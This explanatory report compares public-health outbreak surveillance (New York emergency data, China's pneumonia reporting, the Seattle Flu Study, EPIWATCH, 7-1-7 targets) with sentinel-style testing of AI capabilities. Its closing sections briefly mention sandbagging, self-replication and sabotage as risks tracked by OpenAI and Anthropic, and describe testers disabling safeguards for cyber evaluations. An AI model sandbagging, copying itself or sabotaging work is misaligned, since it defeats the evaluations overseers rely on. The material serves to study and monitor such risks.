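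Raising the threshold reduces false signals but also lowers sensitivity. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. To have only one false signal a year across all 50 series, the department would need a threshold of about 3.4 standard deviations. An outbreak that raises one series by three standard deviations in a week would then produce a signal 36% of the time instead of 75%.

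The department could also wait for more data before deciding, which improves accuracy but gives up some of the time the system was supposed to gain. Issues in Science and Technology reports that health departments typically wait a day or two after an alarm to see whether the count stays high.

False alarms take a lot of work to investigate, partly because nobody can tell which patients are the excess ones. If a hospital expects 50 patients with flu-like illness and sees 55, investigators have to consider all 55. False alarms also add up across a country. If each of about 3,000 US counties ran a single system that gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, the country would average about three false alarms a day.

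Tests with known outbreaks give some idea of what a system can detect at a tolerable rate of false alarms. In one comparison, four research teams ran their algorithms on 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas. A separate group had already identified eight respiratory and seven gastrointestinal outbreaks in the data without telling the teams. When thresholds allowed one false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best algorithms detected all eight respiratory outbreaks and typically six of the seven gastrointestinal ones, usually within about three days. Results were less encouraging in a simulation, where nine extra flu-like cases at one hospital over two days, three times the daily average, had only about a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, even outside the flu season.

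### New York's evaluation, 2001–2004

The four teams' test used past data, so no one had to investigate an alarm in real time. New York's health department later evaluated its own system in daily use. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reviews every vomiting and diarrhoea signal from 15 November 2001 to 15 August 2004. Over that period the system's coverage grew from about 57% of the city's emergency visits to about 90%.

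There were 236 signals, 98 citywide and 138 for local clusters. Of the citywide signals, 73 came during the annual outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus, two common causes of vomiting and diarrhoea. Staff believed that one other citywide signal, after the blackout of August 2003, reflected a real increase in diarrhoea, but they never found the cause. They linked none of the local clusters to an outbreak.

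The department also investigated 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks in those years, each with more than ten people ill, that it had learned about in other ways. The syndromic system detected none of them. Balter and colleagues looked into the reasons:

| Why the system missed the outbreak | Outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Few or no patients visited an emergency department | 36 |
| Many patients were visitors who left the city before falling ill | 2 |
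| Patients used an emergency department outside the system | 3 |
| Patients arrived over several days or weeks | 3 |
| Staff logged a group under a code such as "school incident" | 2 |
| A combination of these problems | 2 |
| No specific reason given | 1 |

For most of these outbreaks, the algorithm hardly mattered, because adults with an upset stomach usually stay at home, where a system that counts emergency visits misses them. In the detection formula for sentinel networks, *p* was close to zero.

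If the 49 outbreaks were a fair sample of the city's small gastrointestinal outbreaks, zero detections would imply, with 95% confidence, a sensitivity below about 6%. The evidence is much weaker for outbreaks that send people to the city's emergency departments, because there were only 11 of those, and zero detections out of 11 is compatible with a sensitivity of up to about 24%.

In one outbreak, about 150 children at a grade school fell ill, and 65 of them went to the same emergency department, which was not part of the surveillance system. A doctor there reported the outbreak the same day. Balter and colleagues later obtained the hospital's data and ran the routine analyses as if it had been taking part. They found six diarrhoea cases from the school's ZIP code on the first day, against 0.2 expected. That was statistically significant, but an excess of six was not unusual among the 138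 local clusters, and they judged that staff would probably not have investigated it. Heffernan and colleagues, writing about what appears to be the same outbreak, had concluded that the system would have detected it if the hospital had taken part. The two conclusions differ on whether a signal that nobody investigates counts as detection.

The routine analyses had put some children under vomiting and others under diarrhoea, which split one signal into two smaller ones. They had also mixed the schoolchildren with patients of all ages. An analysis limited to ages 5 to 17 gave stronger signals on the first and second days. But when Balter and colleagues simulated daily analyses with four age groups and three gastrointestinal categories, they got 296 signals a year on top of the existing system's 86 or so, which would have been more than one a day in total.

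Investigating even a large signal was slow. On 16 and 17 February 2004, emergency departments recorded 1,803 visits for vomiting, against 1,487 expected, and 942 for diarrhoea, against 729 expected. Most patients have gone home by the time such a signal appears. Emergency departments also had little reason to order stool tests that would not change treatment. The health department therefore sent specimen kits for 20 children to five outpatient clinics. Ten children provided specimens, but many of the specimens were inadequate. The state laboratory tested five for viruses, and four were positive for norovirus. The results reached the department on 24 March, five weeks after the signal. By then, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had suggested that norovirus was circulating.

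Some of the 138 local clusters may have been real outbreaks that nobody confirmed. Staff documented only 20 of the 236 investigations in writing, emergency charts contain little about what patients ate, and few patients gave specimens. Counting any such unconfirmed outbreaks would raise the system's positive predictive value but not its usefulness, because the department could not have acted on an outbreak it was unable to confirm. Balter and colleagues also examined only gastrointestinal illness, so their findings provide little evidence about respiratory outbreaks.

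### What defenders say in reply

Defenders of these systems can point out that small restaurant and school outbreaks were never the main target. Heffernan and colleagues designed New York's system to detect moderate to large events, and it had some success with those. On 25 December 2001 it produced a citywide respiratory signal, followed by fever and respiratory signals over the next six days. This was the city's earliest indication of that winter's influenza, two weeks before positive laboratory results began to rise and three weeks before sentinel doctors reported an increase. *Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records* describes a smaller system in Virginia that ran a CUSUM on faxed complaints from seven emergency departments and also showed the start of an influenza epidemic before the sentinel network did.

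The benefit of knowing two weeks earlier depends on what officials can do with the information. They can promote influenza vaccination sooner, but for norovirus they can do little except ask people to wash their hands and keep sick children at home, as New York did in an alert to doctors in November 2002. Balter and colleagues accepted that the system was useful for tracking seasonal epidemics but questioned how much illness the tracking prevented.

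A second use is reassurance. Henning's *Overview of Syndromic Surveillance* includes it among the main purposes of these systems, and New York officials used them this way during the 2001 anthrax attacks and the 2004 Republican National Convention. When no signal appeared, officials could conclude that there was no citywide surge in emergency visits, but they could not rule out a small attack.

Buehler and colleagues recommend checking such reassurance by estimating negative predictive value, the probability that there is no outbreak when there is no signal. This figure can be misleading for very rare events. If an attack occurs on one day in 10,000, a system that never produces a signal still has a negative predictive value of 99.99%.

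The systems are also useful when officials already know that something has happened and want to follow its effects. After the 2003 blackout, New York advised people to throw away perishable food. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in Sydney that took data from 12 of the area's 49 emergency departments and was first tried during the 2003 Rugby World Cup. Heffernan and colleagues also searched New York's records for particular conditions, including measles, dog bites and drug overdoses. In these cases nobody has to decide whether a faint signal is real, so false alarms matter much less.

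The systems are also inexpensive. Heffernan and colleagues put the direct cost to the health department at about $130,000 a year for a city of more than eight million people. That figure excludes most of the cost of investigating alarms, which hospitals share.

The early-warning claim is the hardest to defend. A system can be good at detecting large outbreaks and still add little, because doctors notice large outbreaks too. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the gap between the smallest outbreaks these systems can detect and those that are obvious without them may be small. The influenza signal of December 2001 shows that a gap sometimes exists. But influenza arrives every winter, and officials knew how to interpret the signal. They would not have that experience with an unfamiliar disease, and Balter and colleagues concluded that by the time investigators had explained a citywide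 increase, the problem would probably be widespread.

### Google Flu Trends and present practice

Emergency visits come fairly late in an illness. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to get closer to the first symptoms, estimating influenza activity from how many people searched for related terms. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its peak estimate was about twice the level the CDC reported. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* counts Flu Trends among early efforts that did not work as well as expected.

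People search for influenza because they are ill, but also because they have seen it on the news. CDC's conference volume had warned in 2004 that weather, holidays and other factors unrelated to health could distort indirect data, and that investigators would struggle to trace an anomaly to individual patients. Searches are hard to trace because there is no equivalent of the hospital that a health department can call about a cluster of visits.

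A series with large errors may still be useful for detecting change. *FluBreaks* applied the EARS rules to Google's estimates, with baselines of four or eight weeks. Since these rules compare a series with its own recent past, an estimate that was always double the true value would give the same signals as an accurate one. The rules would fail if the size of the error changed suddenly, as it could if a frightening news story led healthy people to search for flu.

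Medicine sales have a better, though uneven, record. *Syndromic Surveillance* (2026), a review of published experience up to 2025, cites evidence that sales of antidiarrhoeal and rehydration products rose about two weeks before clinically confirmed outbreaks of diarrhoea. Sales of fever and cough medicines led emergency department data by an average of 2.8 days. In Japan, where dispensing rules and habits of consulting doctors differ, pharmacy data added little to influenza monitoring.

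According to the review, health agencies increasingly combine emergency records, pharmacy sales, symptom reports from volunteers and other sources. Integrated systems of this kind, such as ESSENCE in the United States and SurSaUD in France, offer the best balance of sensitivity and specificity (the share of non-events that a system correctly leaves unflagged), but linking and governing the data takes a great deal of work. Across the studies reviewed, syndromic data provided signals 2 to 14 days before laboratory confirmation.

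For emergency departments, the review gives an average sensitivity of 47% and specificity of 92%, from five sources. These figures are only a rough guide because the review uses a selective set of studies and does not weight them by size or quality. Some of the cited research measures how well complaints identify individual patients with a disease, while some measures how well counts identify an epidemic. The review also credits emergency data with the highest sensitivity of any source, yet its average for all approaches is higher, at 53%. It concludes that the evidence is mixed and that the benefits depend heavily on a system's design and on whether anyone can respond.

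### Learning new syndromes from free text

All the systems described so far that read complaints sort them into preset categories, which limits their ability to find something new. If ten people arrive after drinking the same contaminated coffee, a system may count some under vomiting, some under respiratory and some under "other", and none of those totals will change much.

One remedy is to look for unusual words instead of unusual totals. Simple versions compare each word's frequency today with its past frequency, but they flag a lot of misspellings and new abbreviations. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more elaborate method, multidimensional semantic scan (MUSES).

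MUSES uses a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It first learns 25 topics from past complaints to represent ordinary illness. One such topic includes "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". It then learns 25 more from the most recent complaints, making them as different as possible from the first 25, so a new combination of words tends to form its own topic. Finally, it searches for an unexpectedly large number of visits on one of the new topics within one to three hours, at one hospital or across all of them, and within any age range or either sex. This search found a cluster of nine patients who had drunk tainted coffee.

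Nobles and colleagues tested MUSES on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals from 2010 to 2016. City health officials rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from MUSES and the 500 highest from a keyword method, without knowing which method had produced each cluster. They judged 320 of the MUSES clusters and 246 of the keyword clusters meaningful. To find 100 meaningful clusters, officials would have had to read 159 from MUSES or 225 from the keyword method.

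"Meaningful" was a lenient standard, since it included car accidents. Among the top 200 clusters from each method, officials rated 26 from MUSES and 17 from the keyword method as highly relevant to public health. That rating meant a cluster was potentially worth following up, not that anyone had confirmed an outbreak.

In a second blinded test, officials could tell the software which kinds of cluster to keep watching for and which to ignore. Over 38 weeks of 2016 data, the version with feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for a version without it. It showed officials three clusters of a kind they had already dismissed, while the other version showed them 78. Officials rated the top five clusters from each version every day. If there were always five, they rated about 1,330 per version, and about 4% of those from the version with feedback were highly relevant. But dismissing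 a cluster on a screen takes much less time than sending staff to a hospital to check a signal. Nobles and colleagues estimate that the daily review would take a few minutes unless something needed following up.

The team also ran MUSES on data from the first COVID-19 wave, from March to June 2020. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters involved COVID-19, and 32 of the 33 came from newly learned topics, even though coughs and fevers are common. MUSES was less impressive as an early warning. New York confirmed its first case on 1 March, but the first high-scoring cluster that was clearly COVID-19 came on 18 March, with a doubtful one the day before. A lower threshold might have revealed an earlier cluster, but it would also have produced more false ones. Nobles and colleagues caution against treating the absence of a cluster as evidence that nothing is happening.

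Methods for detecting new diseases are hard to test, because researchers only have data on known ones. *Semantic Scan* (2016) tests a related method by hiding a known disease from the software. The researchers removed every complaint with a particular diagnosis code from the records of ten Pennsylvania hospitals, then put some back as an artificial outbreak, in the pattern a simulator predicted for an airborne release of anthrax. They did this for each of the ten most common codes. Nurses already had words for these common conditions, though, and might record vaguer complaints for a truly new disease.

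*Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (Kulessa, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2021) compared published methods for detecting any kind of outbreak, including outbreaks of unknown diseases, with simple statistical benchmarks. On synthetic data and on real data with artificial outbreaks added, the benchmarks were very competitive and often did better than the more elaborate algorithms. The New York officials compared MUSES only with a keyword method and another version of itself, so any advantage over simple statistics remains untested.

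## How the two kinds of surveillance support each other

A syndromic signal does not show what is making people ill, and sentinel sites need a case definition and a test before they can identify a disease. With both kinds of surveillance, investigators can trace an unexplained signal to a new disease and then add it to the list that sentinel sites monitor.

### From an unexplained signal to a routine test

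Suppose an unfamiliar lung infection reaches a city. If all goes well, the response has six steps:

1. Emergency departments record 60 visits for fever and cough in a week when the health department expected 40. This is the nonspecific signal.
2. Nurses take specimens from some of the patients, and a laboratory freezes whatever it does not use.
3. The laboratory tests for known causes. Influenza and other familiar viruses explain most of the illnesses, but a dozen patients test negative for everything.
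4. Officials write a new case definition, such as pneumonia on an X-ray with negative results for the usual viruses. Doctors elsewhere can now count similar patients, although nobody knows the cause.
5. Researchers search the frozen specimens for a germ that these patients share, and develop a specific test for it.
6. Sentinel sites add the test to their weekly routine.

COVID-19 eventually reached the last step. *Expanding the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System* (2025) announced WHO guidance for adding other respiratory viruses with pandemic potential to the organization's influenza network.

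Many investigations end sooner. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of severe pneumonia in Argentina in August 2022. That investigation ended at the third step, when laboratories found *Legionella*, a known bacterium. The investigation of an outbreak of severe hepatitis in children the same year reached the fourth step. The usual hepatitis viruses, A to E, did not explain the illness, so WHO issued a case definition, and 35 countries had reported 1,115 matching cases by August. Researchers were still looking for the cause when the paper was written.

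Sentinel results also make syndromic signals easier to interpret. Suppose a city normally has 1,000 visits a week for respiratory illness, and tests on a sample of patients suggest that known viruses cause 60% of these visits. That leaves 400 unexplained. One week there are 1,200 visits, and known viruses account for only 50%, which leaves 600 unexplained. Total visits have risen by 20%, which might not set off an alarm, but unexplained visits have risen by 50%.

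The sequence often breaks down because investigators have no specimen, too few staff to follow up the signal, or no authority to run the test. In New York, for example, most patients had gone home by the time a signal appeared.

### How much a second system adds

Suppose that 60 of every 100 outbreaks belong to categories that a sentinel system watches, and that it detects 90% of those. It detects 54 outbreaks and misses the other 46. A syndromic system detects 30% of all outbreaks, whatever their category and whether or not the sentinel system has found them. The combined share is:

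P(either) = P(sentinel) + P(syndromic) − P(both) = 0.54 + 0.30 − (0.54 × 0.30) = 0.678

Adding the syndromic system raises detection from 54% to about 68%. Of the 13.8 extra outbreaks detected, 12 are in unwatched categories. A syndromic system that would perform poorly on its own can therefore be a useful addition.

However, two systems are rarely independent. Suppose both depend on patients visiting a doctor or hospital, and that nobody seeks care in 36 of the 100 outbreaks. These are the 6 watched outbreaks that the sentinel system misses and 30 of the 40 unwatched ones. The syndromic system still detects 30 outbreaks, all among the 64 in which people seek care. If it is equally likely to detect each of the 64, the sentinel system will already have found about 25 of those 30.

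| Outbreaks detected, per 100 | Watched categories (60) | Unwatched categories (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel system alone | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Added by an independent syndromic system | 1.8 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Added when both miss people who never seek care | 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Combined detection is then about 59%, although each system is as sensitive as before. The same two sensitivities could give any total from 54%, if the syndromic system found only what the sentinel system also found, to 84%, if the two never overlapped.

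Comparing the two systems' findings would not reveal the shared blind spot. Epidemiologists sometimes use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the total number of events from two lists. They multiply the lengths of the lists and divide by the number of events that appear on both. For the independent systems, this gives 54 × 30 / 16.2 = 100, the correct total. For the systems with the shared blind spot, it gives 54 × 30 / 25.3 = 64, which leaves out every outbreak in which nobody sought care. Two AI monitors that relied on the same company's usage records would have a similar problem.

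A second system is therefore most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. Data on medicine sales and school absences are noisy, but they cover people who never see a doctor.

### China's system for pneumonia of unknown cause

Chinese authorities tried to build much of this sequence into routine medical care. According to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*, their surveillance of unexplained pneumonia began the year after the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Hospitals and clinics had to report any patient without a clear diagnosis who had a fever, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, a normal or low white-cell count early in the illness, and no improvement after three to five days of antimicrobial treatment. The last two criteria help exclude ordinary bacterial pneumonia.

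*Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* (Xiang, Havers et al., 2013) reviews the system's first nine years. The system worked fairly well for one known disease, identifying 39 of mainland China's 43 confirmed human cases of H5N1 avian influenza, but it was much less suited to finding an unknown one. Laboratories had to test for H5N1 and SARS, and later for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). If a patient had neither H5N1 nor SARS and there was no other diagnosis, officials recorded a "disease of other unknown cause" and investigated no further, even though a search for a new disease would start with such cases. Of the 976 reports with a recorded outcome, 744 had no clear final diagnosis.

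Clusters were an exception. If two or more patients had a known link and provincial experts could not explain their illness, the specimens went to the national laboratory. This was a sensible way to save effort, because a new contagious disease should produce linked cases, but it depended on somebody noticing the link. In a later pilot study, interviewers found that 58 of 303 patients had been in close contact with someone who had a similar illness. Doctors had recorded the presence or absence of such contact in only about 5% of the medical records.

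Few patients entered the system. A study cited by Xiang and colleagues found 442 qualifying patients at six hospitals in a single year, while the whole country reported an average of about 110 a year. Doctors who reported a patient had extra work, including collecting specimens and supplying information to expert committees, and usually learned only whether the patient had SARS or H5N1.

In the spring of 2013, another avian influenza virus, H7N9, began to infect people. Officials let specimens go to laboratories without committee review and relaxed the rule about failed treatment. Doctors then reported 1,118 cases of unexplained pneumonia in five weeks, more than in the previous nine years, and 94 of them were H7N9. But 90% of the reports came from the ten affected provinces and cities, which had 43% of the population. Doctors were mostly reporting cases where they already suspected H7N9.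 The extra reports also strained laboratories and investigators, so officials restored the old procedures, and reporting fell.

*Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 study in which trained staff at two hospitals in Anhui Province checked every relevant admission for three months. Of 2,619 patients with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the case definition, and doctors reported none of them to the national system. One case passed through every level of the hospital to the local disease control centre, but went no further after the specimen tested negative for influenza.

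For each unreported case, the researchers asked the responsible doctor why it had not been reported. In 76% of the interviews, the doctor did not know the system existed, and in 53%, the doctor did not understand the case definition. None of the 37 doctors interviewed at the general hospital had heard of the system, compared with 55% at the other hospital, which specialized in infectious diseases and had treated avian influenza. National training had stopped in 2008. Two hospitals cannot represent the more than 20,000 in the country, but the organizers had chosen these two partly because they were willing to cooperate, so reporting elsewhere was not necessarily better.

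Better training would have produced too many reports. Xiang and colleagues estimate that full reporting would bring in hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than laboratories could test or officials could investigate. They recommend changing the system so that fewer patients qualify, but a narrower definition might exclude the next new disease. Hospitals could instead keep the broad definition and swab a random sample, much as French doctors swab the first two eligible patients each week. If they swabbed one qualifying patient in a hundred, the detection formula gives a 95% chance that the sample would include a new disease by the time about 300 qualifying patients had it. The laboratory would still have to recognize the disease among many other unexplained specimens.

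These studies cover the years before COVID-19, so they cannot settle how well the system worked in Wuhan in December 2019.

### The Seattle Flu Study

Doctors in China often failed to start the sequence, while researchers in Seattle had plenty of specimens but lacked clear authority to test them for a new virus. The Seattle Flu Study began in November 2018 to learn how influenza and other respiratory infections spread through the city. Its researchers used leftover hospital samples, kiosks and home test kits, and had processed more than 19,000 nasal swabs before COVID-19, according to the study.

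When the first known COVID-19 patient in Washington State was identified, the researchers had a way to look for other cases. The Las Vegas Sun reported that federal and state officials said the researchers could not repurpose the study, because its participants had not given explicit permission and its laboratories were not certified for clinical work. By 25 February 2020 the team had decided to test without government approval. It soon found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled recently.

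Both of the officials' objections had a purpose, since certification protects patients from unreliable results and consent lets people decide how their specimens are used. *Early Detection of Covid-19 through a Citywide Pandemic Surveillance Platform* (Chu, Englund and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants had agreed to tests for influenza and other respiratory pathogens. This suggests that the harder question was whether the team could act on the results. After 4 March, an ethics board allowed the researchers to notify participants and health authorities under an exemption for public health surveillance. GeekWire reported that the team had also worked with state regulators to find a way to continue. One member suggested that the team would use data from a University of Washington laboratory that had just received emergency clearance for coronavirus testing.

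The teenager's specimen, collected on 24 February, was at the time the first documented case of community transmission in the United States. Chu and colleagues say that the results led to an assessment of how far the virus had spread around Seattle and sped up the public health response. The study showed that a known virus, for which a specific test already existed, was spreading where officials had not found it. As with the 2009 influenza virus in California, the discovery depended partly on swabs collected for another purpose.

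The home kits also gave evidence about the blind spot in the coverage calculation. Among 2,353 people who enrolled online and completed testing between 1 January and 9 March, 25 had the virus, and only seven of those had sought medical care. A system that relied on clinics could not have found the other 18 at that point. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share who sought care is wide, roughly 12% to 49%. Some participants had been ill for less than two days and may have seen a doctor later. People who volunteer online for a home test may also be less inclined than others to visit a clinic.

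### EPIWATCH and outbreaks without a diagnosis

Some systems find signals without access to patients. EPIWATCH, developed at the University of New South Wales, uses AI to search news and other public sources in 46 languages for reports of possible outbreaks. Honeyman and colleagues, who work for or are affiliated with EPIWATCH, used it to study outbreaks whose cause was unknown when they were reported. They looked for at least two linked cases and a suspected infection.

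A review of 1,404 articles published between the end of 2019 and the start of 2023 identified 310 such outbreaks, 249 in people and 61 in animals. A search covering the three months after each event found a diagnosis for 32 of the human outbreaks and 14 of the animal outbreaks, or about 15% of the total. The causes found in people were mostly familiar, such as norovirus, malaria and carbon monoxide poisoning. Diagnoses were more common in high-income economies (40%) than in middle-income ones (11%).

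The gap probably reflects differences in laboratories and health services, but may also reflect differences in news coverage. A local newspaper may report a mysterious fever and never mention that a laboratory later identified dengue. Some of the outbreaks may not have been real, because EPIWATCH does not validate the reports it collects. India accounted for 110 of the 310 outbreaks, perhaps partly because the system searches several Indian languages. The 15% figure is therefore stronger evidence that public signals seldom lead to a public diagnosis than that investigators seldom find the cause.

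EPIWATCH did sometimes find reports early. In Argentina, it picked up the pneumonia cluster about a week before the provincial health ministry notified WHO. Its lead was less impressive in the hepatitis outbreak, where it found a news report on 6 April 2022, nine days before WHO's first public report but after Scottish cases had been reported on 31 March. News searches can reveal outbreaks that official systems miss, but only if someone notices the illness and tells a journalist.

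### WHO's two channels and its "mosaic"

WHO divides surveillance differently, into indicator-based and event-based. Indicator-based surveillance routinely collects structured data, such as weekly counts of influenza-like illness, from regular sources. Event-based surveillance collects less structured information about possible health threats, such as news stories, rumours, and calls from teachers or doctors. Officials then check whether each report is true. ILINet, a sentinel system, and New York's emergency department system, a syndromic one, are both indicator-based, while EPIWATCH is event-based. An event-based system can pick up a single unusual incident that would barely change a weekly count.

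International rules now cover incidents that are not on a set list. *Redefining syndromic surveillance* (2011) describes a WHO trial of syndromic reporting in 22 countries from 1997 to 1999, while WHO was revising the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting health threats across borders. WHO concluded that syndromic reporting was valuable within countries but unsuitable for the regulations. The version adopted in 2005 instead covers any event that may be an international public health emergency, so a country may have to report an event before anyone has diagnosed it.

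WHO has tried to combine the various surveillance systems for respiratory viruses in a framework called *Crafting the mosaic* (2023). According to WHO's *Surveillance for respiratory viruses of epidemic and pandemic potential*, no single system can meet every need, so each country should choose its objectives first and then the methods that suit them. The framework groups objectives under early warning, monitoring between pandemics, and guiding the use of interventions such as vaccines. WHO wants more than 90% of its member states to have such a combination of systems in place by 2033. This target measures how many countries adopt the approach, but not how many outbreaks they detect.

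The choice between high-risk and representative sites is one example of matching methods to objectives, as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026). A country that runs several systems can use both kinds of site.

Several surveillance systems can run without anyone combining their results. *Syndromic Surveillance 2.0* (Ramchand, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Army, found that efforts to track epidemics before clinical confirmation often operated separately. It also found many strategies for following an established outbreak but relatively few for detecting one as it emerged.

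### The 7-1-7 target

A country can check how well its surveillance works, from detection through response, by timing each step. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* describes a target, first proposed in 2021, for health systems to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete early response actions within seven days of notification.

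Few countries meet all three parts consistently. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) covers 148 outbreaks. Of these, 62% met the detection target, 75% the notification target and 47% the response target, but only about 28% met all three. The most common obstacles were a lack of resources for the response (30% of outbreaks), doctors' failure to suspect the disease (28%) and problems with laboratory confirmation (27%). These obstacles resemble the failures in China and New York.

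*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that half of 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025 met the full 7-1-7 target, but none of the events in hotels did.

The figures include only outbreaks that somebody eventually detected, so they measure the speed of detection but not its sensitivity. If a health system detects four outbreaks within a week and misses six, its recorded detection rate is 100%. These data are again most likely to miss people who do not seek care. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) identifies delayed care-seeking as the most widely shared problem, reported in studies in Cambodia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia.

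## Sentinel tests for known AI capability domains

AI testing already has most of the parts of a sentinel system. Testers choose a few capability domains in advance, write tasks for each, and give the same tasks to successive models. A fixed test repeated in this way is a sentinel test. AI testers do not generally use the term, and the comparison in the table below is an argument by analogy.

| Influenza network | AI testing | Example |
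|---|---|---|
| Site | Capability domain | Cyber attack |
| Specimen | A model with its tools | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with access to a test network |
| Laboratory assay | Test suite | A simulated attack in 32 steps |
| Case definition | Capability threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity |
| Sampling schedule | Dates of testing | Each new release |

The specimen includes the tools because a model's score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and a cap on tokens limits how long a model can work on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has found that raising the cap changes both a model's measured capability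 and how fast the best models appear to improve.

Safeguards also affect test results. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared several models' cyber skills. They disabled the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure the most those models could do, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public versions have these safeguards, so an ordinary user may get less out of the same model.

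### Sampling tasks instead of patients

An influenza network needs many patients because each might carry a different virus, whereas copies of an AI model are identical. If testers show that one copy can exploit a certain flaw in a web server, every other copy with the same tools can do it too. Output varies by chance between runs, so testers still need several attempts at each task, but they learn nothing extra by using a different copy.

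Testers have to sample tasks. The detection formula for sentinel networks still applies, with tasks in place of cases. Suppose a model can solve 5% of the tasks in a domain. If testers draw 20 tasks from the domain at random, the chance that the model solves at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. For a 95% chance, they would need 59 tasks.

Test writers can't draw tasks at random because no one has a list of all the tasks in a domain. They tend to choose tasks they can describe clearly and score easily. If no one writes a particular kind of task, the chance of detection is zero, as it was in the French departments without a participating doctor.

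### The domains developers track

Developers publish lists of the domains they consider most dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three, called Tracked Categories, which The Decoder lists as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the list may change.

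OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks qualify for its main list, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. This criterion is sensible because a sentinel system can't run without a test, but it could exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI puts risks that it understands less well or cannot yet evaluate properly on a second list, called Research Categories. These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes them as "future-facing".

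Legal requirements seem to produce a longer list. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

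Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Cyber attack, one of the most heavily tested domains, has no threshold of its own, although Anthropic notes that it handles some important risks under other policies.

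So far, Anthropic's evaluations under the fourth threshold cover only AI research. Anthropic expects current systems to be suited to this field, says that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner, and finds AI research easier to assess than the other fields. Choosing a field partly because it is easier to assess is a bit like placing sentinel sites where doctors happen to volunteer. It is practical, but it leaves robotics and energy untested.

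A threshold works like a case definition. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the Critical cyber level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI applied this definition to Astra in two stages, much as the health department in the invented town had "probable" and "confirmed" cases. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused some of its work on Astra and on cyber research before this second decision.

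Such case definitions leave a lot to judgement. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls OpenAI's lower "High" threshold for cybersecurity vague. It also argues that emphasising automation could be a mistake, because AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work.

A model would cross Anthropic's more numerical threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain. The threshold resembles a case definition without a settled laboratory test, because Anthropic says it cannot yet give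 much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Developers also test models at times other than release. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and issues an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. OpenAI evaluates models during research, before employees use them for practical work, and before outside release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Testing before release is valuable because a release gives many people the same capability on the same day.

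### A series of results: the 32-step network attack

AISI tests successive models on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", an artificial computer network for practising attacks. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In most of the results below, each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

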